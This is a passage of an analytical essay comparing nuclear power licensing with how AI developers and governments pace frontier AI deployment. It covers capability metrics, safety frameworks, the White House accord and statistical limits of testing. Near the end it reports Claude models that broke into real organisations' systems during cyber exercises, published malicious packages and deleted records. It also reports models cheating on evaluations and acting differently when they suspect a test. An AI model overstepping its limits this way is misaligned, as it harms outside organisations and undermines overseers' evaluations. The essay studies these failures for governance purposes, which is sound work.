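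In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $n$ is the number of tokens. People often quote the perplexity, $e^L$, instead. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a better model would have a lower one. The proposal is very close to a hold point. As Kaplan describes it, developers would commit not to cross a given limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

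Loss does well on the measurement and control tests during pretraining because a developer can check it repeatedly and stop at the limit. Stops might come quickly at the current pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's published figures and found that log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

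Loss does not reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's scale, as they appear to be, the gap is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Developers could also cheat, for example by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it appear weaker than it was.

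### Length of task completed unaided

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use this version of METR's formula as their baseline:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

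Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 2 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds on about 73 percent of one-hour tasks and 12 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects reading the horizon as a measure of how long an AI system can safely act alone, though the name suggests this.

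METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Time horizons at the frontier had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, starting from GPT-5's figure, the newest frontier models would reach about 37 hours by December 2026. In May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable, so it could not have measured 37 hours reliably with the tasks it was using then. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

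In November, METR added much longer tasks, including some that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Correcting for noise in the human task times might also lower the longest horizons by about 30 percent, although METR (2026) could not rule out anything from zero to 60 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that a systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but would barely change the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes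 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Real work may differ even more from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and no operator can set that horizon to four hours and hold it there. The horizon is therefore useful evidence for deciding whether to trust an agent with a job, but it can't play the part of reactor power.

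### Permissions and tools

Whoever deploys an AI agent can set its permissions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver steps in only when the agent needs consent or gets stuck, and an observer can only watch the agent or stop it. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so the same model can run at any level.

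On most systems, staff can look up which accounts and tools an agent has, log what it does and revoke its access within seconds. Revoking access does not restore a deleted database or recall a sent email, so some danger remains, much as decay heat remains after a reactor trip.

The levels indicate little about what the agent can access. An agent that sorts holiday photos at the observer level is less dangerous than one that proposes changes to a power grid at the approver level. A useful permission scale would need to cover both oversight and access. Its steps would still be unequal, because permission to make payments may matter more than ten permissions to read files.

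The official level can also overstate the oversight. If a person approves 500 actions an hour without reading them, the agent is officially at the approver level but in practice close to the observer level. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish measures that include its ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its own systems. That would help show whether the approvals provide real oversight.

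### Users and copies

A company can count the people using a system and the copies running at any moment, and it can cap both numbers and cut them quickly. Outsiders have less information. A developer's computing budget gives them a very rough idea of how many copies it could run, though that budget also pays for training and experiments. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

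Harm should rise in proportion to the number of copies if they fail independently. If each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any day, together they will average about one a day. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, as the four safety divisions of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor would if they all ran the same program. If the mistake came from a shared trigger, such as a malicious web page they all read, the average would be the same, but nothing might happen for years and then all 1,000 agents could fail together, causing 1,000 times the harm of a single mistake in one day.

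### The share of research done by AI

If AI does more of a developer's research, new models may arrive faster than people can learn to control them. One simple measure of AI's contribution is the share of code it writes. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an investor's newsletter. But this share doesn't show how much slower the work would be without AI.

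METR tried to estimate that effect in October 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

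People also disagree about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. METR's estimate is 80 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below 50 percent, because Anthropic also had more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}.$$

If AI doubles the effective labor and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. Doubling the labor alone would raise progress by only 46 percent.

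A developer could restrict which research tasks it gives to AI, so this quantity partly passes the control test. But two careful analysts can disagree about its value by 30 percentage points, so it would be a poor basis for a stop at, say, 60 percent. It also tracks only one kind of danger. AI agents in a hospital, for example, could do great damage without contributing to AI research.

### One model in two deployments

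Suppose a company offers the same model in two ways. One million people each use it as a chat assistant for 15 minutes a day, and 1,000 agents run around the clock with permission to change production systems, the live computers that a business and its customers depend on. The chat service averages $1{,}000{,}000 \times 15/1{,}440 \approx 10{,}400$ conversations at once.

| Quantity | Chat assistant | Agents | Which ranks higher |
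|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Same model | Same model | Neither |
| Measured capability | Same model | Same model | Neither |
| Task length, tested with the same tools | Same model | Same model | Neither |
| Permissions | Answers questions | Change live systems without approval | Agents |
| Copies running at once | About 10,400 | 1,000 | Chat assistant |
| Share of the developer's research | None | Depends on whose systems they are | Agents, if they work for the developer |

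Half of the candidates can't be used to tell the two deployments apart, and ranking by permissions gives the opposite order from ranking by copies. The right order depends on which harm matters. If each person asks five questions a day and one answer in a million leads to a serious injury, the chat service causes five injuries a day. If each agent makes a change every ten minutes and one change in 100,000 causes a major outage, the agents cause about 1.4 outages a day. The chat service has more accidents, but each one happens only after someone acts on an answer they could have ignored. A single outage could affect everyone who relies on the system before anyone can object.

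### One limit, several limits or none

The main argument for using one number is that people can tell whether someone has crossed it. Nobody had to debate whether Shoreham was running above 5 percent power. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a common metric would let developers compare themselves and agree on safety standards. A single number is also harder to manipulate than a long written argument that a system is safe, as Larsen and colleagues concede, though they criticize this metric.

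But a limit on one quantity encourages developers to increase the others. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that if companies had to limit pretraining, they would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

A reactor's license caps its total power, but operators must also keep temperature, pressure, coolant flow and the heat from each part of the core within bounds. At St. Lucie in 1976, total power was within its limit while damaged poison rods were distorting the distribution of heat. A company could cap the number of copies of an AI agent at each level of permission, such as 1,000 that need approval for every change and ten that don't. It could then raise one cap at a time, which would make the cause of any new problem easier to find. Larsen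 and colleagues likewise see a loss limit as one part of a wider set of rules.

Each extra limit is another that somebody can forget. Senior managers in Seabrook's control room did not know about the 17 percent limit that the crew violated. A long list also gives a company more chances to argue that missing one item doesn't matter.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each additional unit means the same amount. This is the first objection to using any single number, because without such a scale, a rule that capability may rise by 10 percent at a time has no clear meaning. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply rules to developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing. A spending threshold could determine which companies to regulate, but not how fast a regulated company should expand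 a particular deployment.

Lewis's objection is strong against limits on capability, weaker against limits on permissions, and much weaker against limits on copies, which anyone can count. A company can treat each new kind of access as a separate decision, much as 10 CFR 50.59 requires engineers to answer eight questions about a change instead of calculating one score. It can then cap the number of agents that receive that access. This combination is the closest equivalent to reactor power, while capability and task length are better used as evidence for deciding when to raise the caps.

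| Quantity | Current evidence | Measured while running? | Set by the operator? | Quickly reduced? | Tracks possible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Under $10^{26}$ operations for most 2026 Claude models (Kaplan) | Fixed before use; counting rules vary | Only before training | Only by replacing the model | Weakly |
| Measured capability | Highest index score rising 14 points a year (Epoch AI) | No, needs separate tests | Only roughly, in training | Only by replacing the model | Partly |
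| Task length | Unreliable above 16 hours on the tasks used in May 2026 (METR) | No, takes at least one to two weeks | No | Only by replacing the model | Partly |
| Permissions and tools | Five levels of autonomy (Feng and colleagues) | Yes, from access records | Yes | Yes, but past actions remain | Yes, in unequal steps |
| Users or copies | No common public count; compute spending is a rough guide (You) | Yes, by the company | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a given set of permissions |
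| AI's share of research | AI's part in the speedup put at 80 percent or below 50 (Tadepalli) | No, estimates disagree | Partly | Partly | For one kind of harm |

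## Which parts of this process do AI companies and governments already use?

AI companies already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and name the people who approve a launch, but they mostly lack an outsider who can refuse one. As of late 2026, no company in the United States or the European Union needs a public agency's permission before it deploys a new model. Most of the existing rules come from the companies' own frontier safety frameworks.

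### How exact are the criteria?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds: two for help with chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage important work, and one for systems that could automate AI research. Above each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that it has contained the risk.

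Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. The NRC had a similar problem with reactor software in the 1990s and settled for approving a development process. But it put that process on the ITAAC list and could refuse to let a plant load fuel. Anthropic, by contrast, offers its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

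The threshold for automated research comes closest to a numerical criterion. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It would also count as crossed if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and even faster progress seemed likely to follow. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

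$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

The range of METR's October estimate of the speedup at Anthropic includes this threshold, and analysts disagree about how much of the speedup AI caused. METR also used a different baseline from Anthropic, whose baseline includes the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. Honest reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

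OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A "High" capability could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open a new route. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels at which a model could be dangerous without extra safeguards. All three companies have written criteria in advance, as nuclear plants do, but their criteria are less precise. An inspector can measure a 3-inch gap, while these capability levels leave a lot to the judgment of whoever picks and interprets the tests.

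### Does anyone have to stop?

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained something very like a hold point. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and one of two conditions holds. Either Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk.

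Anthropic's reason is that if it paused alone, the developers with "the weakest protections" would set the pace. An American reactor owner doesn't have this problem, because the NRC can hold other owners to the same rules. The new promise doesn't cover the situation that worries Anthropic, a careless competitor close behind it. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that commits it to very little.

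On paper, OpenAI and Google both have a stop, while Anthropic has a partial one. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying a model with a High capability, and requires them during development as well for a model with a Critical capability. It may relax these requirements if a competitor deploys a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The February 2025 version of Google's rules allowed general deployment of a model that had reached a critical level only after a corporate governance body had accepted the written case for its safety.

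Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not before each launch. If it deploys a significantly more capable model to the public, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model it uses internally, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. The company can therefore use such a model for research before outsiders see the analysis, whereas a nuclear licensee must satisfy every ITAAC entry before loading fuel.

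### Who gives the approval?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. According to The Decoder, leadership bases those decisions on reports about the model's capabilities and safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review, welcomes some of Google's changes but calls the governance section thin and criticizes the company's reliance on internal judgment.

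This resembles Watts Bar, where the plant manager approved each increase in power after hearing from a review group. But the NRC had already decided that Watts Bar could operate, and it could order the plant to stop. None of the three frameworks includes approval by someone independent of the builder.

Anthropic has fairly detailed rules for outside reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, their income shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies, and the trust must approve them. In some respects, those conditions go further than the NRC's first criteria at Diablo Canyon. Reviewers may also publish their disagreements without disclosing confidential information.

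But Anthropic has to use a reviewer only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic asks reviewers for comments within 30 days but doesn't have to wait for them before deciding, so a reviewer can't delay a launch, though criticism can embarrass the company.

### Changing the safeguards, and the rules

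Like a reactor licensee under 10 CFR 50.59, Anthropic can make many changes to its safeguards without outside approval. It must follow the practices described in its risk report or track and report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It should also try to ensure that lasting changes don't "significantly increase" the risk. This is partial change control, because Anthropic has no equivalent of the NRC's 10 percent test for a minimal increase, and no agency can overrule its judgment of whether an increase is significant.

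Anthropic can also change the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and it publishes each with a list of changes, which makes the history easier to follow.

That history includes several cases in which Anthropic loosened or redefined a requirement as it became inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) records that the company once missed a three-month deadline for a round of evaluations by three days. The company disclosed the miss, argued that the extra time had improved the work, and extended the interval to six months.

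On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its ASL-3 security measures had to stop. Eight days later, it applied those measures for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It said that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around the model's safeguards, not a few employees stealing the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out" that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research was increasingly difficult, though it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't. The company published the full rewrite two weeks later and revised the threshold's definition again in April and July.

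Each of these changes has a plausible explanation, and rules for a new technology should change as people learn. Southern also had a plausible explanation for the narrow gap at Vogtle, but it had to convince the NRC, whereas Anthropic had to convince only its own board.

### Two cases from 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet launched. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations.

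The wording "cannot rule out" rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra could carry out a catastrophic attack, it would have applied the stricter rules too late. Anthropic used the same reasoning in 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. But under OpenAI's framework, its own leadership still decided when Astra's safeguards were good enough, and by mid-November the company was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

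Anthropic imposed a clearer hold on November 30, when it postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had previously disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems during testing. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

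That condition gives Anthropic a reason to look at results before going ahead, but an outsider can't tell in advance which results would meet it. At Vermont Yankee, Entergy also had to wait for set periods, but it had a stress limit to meet and had promised not to proceed if the NRC staff identified a safety concern. The pause also covers only general release, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), so it doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from using the models internally.

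A short pause may hurt a company's competitive position less than companies fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. Investors might have reacted very differently to a year-long pause.

### What governments require

| Rule | The company's duties | What a public body can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks; companies that signed the code also report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office | Evaluate the model, ask the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a company that refuses |
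| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by launch | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing new |
| Federal testing agreements | Share early versions of models | Test them before launch |

The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, uses the terms closest to those for nuclear plants. Companies that sign it write their own acceptance criteria for serious risks and promise to proceed only if a model meets them. They send the AI Office a report but don't need its approval. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is the nearest thing to a veto in any of these rules, but it is mainly useful after launch, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The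 AI Act set August 2, 2026, as the date when the Commission could begin fining providers of general-purpose models.

SB 53 makes some promises legally binding, because California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. These rules are sensible, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

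Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document from the one that covers their legal duties. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May that covers its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Reactor owners similarly distinguish a plant's licensing basis from their own procedures, but the NRC has to approve the license.

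The main instrument in Washington is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. It has four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

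The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

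On this timetable, the auditors will be in place before the minimum standards are, so at first they may have little to audit against. Each company also hires its own auditors. PG&E hired its own reviewers at Diablo Canyon too, but the NRC had to approve its choice.

The federal government also tests some models before launch. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A June 2 executive order led to a wider voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, but the government kept it confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't know what federal reviewers look for or what happens if they find it.

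### Should a public body be able to refuse?

The case for licensing predates most of these rules. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that self-regulation was an important first step but would not be enough. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance, which could include licenses to deploy frontier models or even to develop them. They would have limited licensing to the most dangerous activities.

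Jeremy Howard (2023), an AI researcher and entrepreneur, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing would concentrate power in the few companies able to get a license and weaken the open development that helps society defend itself. Requiring licenses only for the largest developers would spare small companies the paperwork, but it would only partly address his objection, because those developers would still control the most powerful models.

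Amodei now also wants legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The White House has so far preferred to let the companies police themselves, although the accord allows for later laws.

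A serious objection to any approval system is that it may be too slow. In an earlier essay, Amodei described political institutions as very slow, and the NRC is months late in rewriting its rules. But the NRC made its final decision on Vogtle Unit 3 in only five days, because its staff had followed the work for years. Embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, could help an AI regulator decide quickly in the same way. Anthropic has begun working with some, though no regulator backs them.

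Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the approval system for drugs would transfer easily to AI. They argue that regulators would struggle to define the product, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and that many companies may share responsibility for one system. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. They suggest that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable. A regulator could also avoid part of the problem of defining the product by approving specific permissions and numbers of copies instead of the model itself.

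Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company that develops the AI. They note that some risks come from how a developer secures its research or uses models internally, which a rule triggered by a product launch might not cover. Their approach would suit Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal research agents well. But a well-run company can still launch a dangerous system, just as Southern's company-wide quality programs did not prevent the cable problems at Vogtle. Somebody would therefore have to check individual deployments too.

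## Can tests at one step show that the next step is safe for an AI system?

Tests at one step can show that the next is safe if the next step is only moderately larger and involves the same kind of work. They are much weaker evidence if the next step gives the system new powers, or if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

Nuclear engineers can rely more on their tests than AI developers can, because they have equations that describe how a reactor behaves. The same physics applies at 5 percent power and at 100 percent, so they can use measurements from one level to calculate what should happen at the next. Nobody has equations like these for a language model. A developer can count how often a model makes some mistake in 1,000 tasks, but can't calculate from its parameters what it will do in a new kind of task.

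Reactor models fail too. The fuel prediction for Japan's high-temperature reactor was wrong, but engineers could trace much of the error to a physical cause and improve the model. It is usually harder to find out why an AI model did something unexpected.

### How far a clean record reaches

Without a good model of behavior, a company can still count failures. Suppose an AI agent completes $n$ tasks with no serious failure. If it fails on each task independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

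$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean tasks the bound is 0.3 percent, so a next step of 10,000 tasks could still bring up to about 30 serious failures. A larger first test doesn't change this if the next step is still ten times as large, because $10n \times 3/n = 30$ for any number of test tasks $n$.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean test of 1,000 tasks | Average failures in the next 10,000 |
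|---|---|---|
| 1 in 333 | 5 percent | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37 percent | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 percent | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 percent | 0.1 |

The upper bound falls to one expected failure only if the company limits the next step to a third of the number of tasks already completed. Growing from 1,000 tasks to a million would then take about 24 steps, compared with three if each step had ten times as many tasks as all the earlier ones combined. One expected failure may be acceptable if it would cause an hour's outage, but not if it could kill people.

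The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Reviewers can miss failures in practice, because a model that exploits a flaw in the test can appear to have completed a difficult task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

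The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 1,000 tasks came from ten customers, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the customer's software. The company has then in effect run only ten tests, and the upper bound is failure for 26 percent of customers. Testing might also never include a trigger that would make every copy of the agent fail.

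If the next step differs in kind, the old record may not provide any bound. An agent that has read a million files without trouble may never have changed a live database. A new version of the model also needs a new count, unless the company can show that the update didn't affect the relevant behavior. Even more of the same work can cross a threshold, as happened with the steam lines at Quad Cities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

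### Forecasting failures before they happen

A developer would learn more from a quantity that rises before any failure appears, much as a neutron count rises before a reactor goes critical. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. If the model refuses 99 times in 100, that probability is 1 percent, although a single attempt would usually look safe. Across $n$ questions with probabilities $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

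$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With 10,000 questions at 0.01 percent each, it is about 63 percent.

Much of the danger comes from the few riskiest questions, and a larger set will usually contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that $-\ln p$ for the riskiest question tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability $p$ of 0.1 percent and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 percent, so $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a probability of about 4.6 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13 percent.

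Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 questions to estimate the risk from 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models tested, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent were too low. A forecast like this could give a useful warning, but a factor of ten is far larger than the 10 percent tolerance for control rods at St. Lucie. The method also assumes that people will ask the same sorts of questions after release as in the test, but real attackers change their approach when one fails.

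OpenAI has come closer to the nuclear practice of writing down the prediction before the test. Its researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply and have a new model write another. They count each kind of misbehavior in the new replies, predict its rate after release, and later compare the prediction with the rate in real use. They tested the method on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before they could see any data from its real use.

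Some kinds of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common with GPT-5.4. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that its method correctly predicted the direction of 92 percent of these changes, compared with 54 percent for a baseline that used deliberately difficult prompts. Across the GPT-5 models, the median error in the predicted rate was a factor of 1.5.

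This is probably the best available evidence that developers can predict a model's everyday behavior, but it doesn't extend to very rare failures. Even if one model had gone through all 1.3 million conversations without a serious failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.3 per million, or 2,300 in a billion conversations. Agents are also harder to simulate than chat, because the test has to imitate the tools they use. And if no model has had a particular permission before, there are no old conversations to replay.

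### Four tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's pre-release tests had this kind of gap. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Each happened during an exercise in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected.

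| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Gained access to an outside system | Wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it recognized the mistake |
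| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Treated nearly all of them as part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents. The company thought at the time that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that this explanation relied too much on what the models wrote about themselves. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was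 unambiguous.

Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

One earlier result might have served as a warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and gave only the first extra training meant to teach it to respect boundaries. The second did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose the second because employees found it much more usable, and now regards leaving out the training as a mistake. As with the control rod measurements at St. Lucie, a result within tolerance can still reflect a real difference.

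The incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on the choice of tasks. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But when AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave a model no comparable opportunity. A company that applied the $3/n$ formula to all of them would get a tiny bound with almost no bearing on the failure rate in security exercises.

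### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic later built a simulated version of these exercises and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had written that their surroundings were fake, which was true this time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognized that they were in a test.

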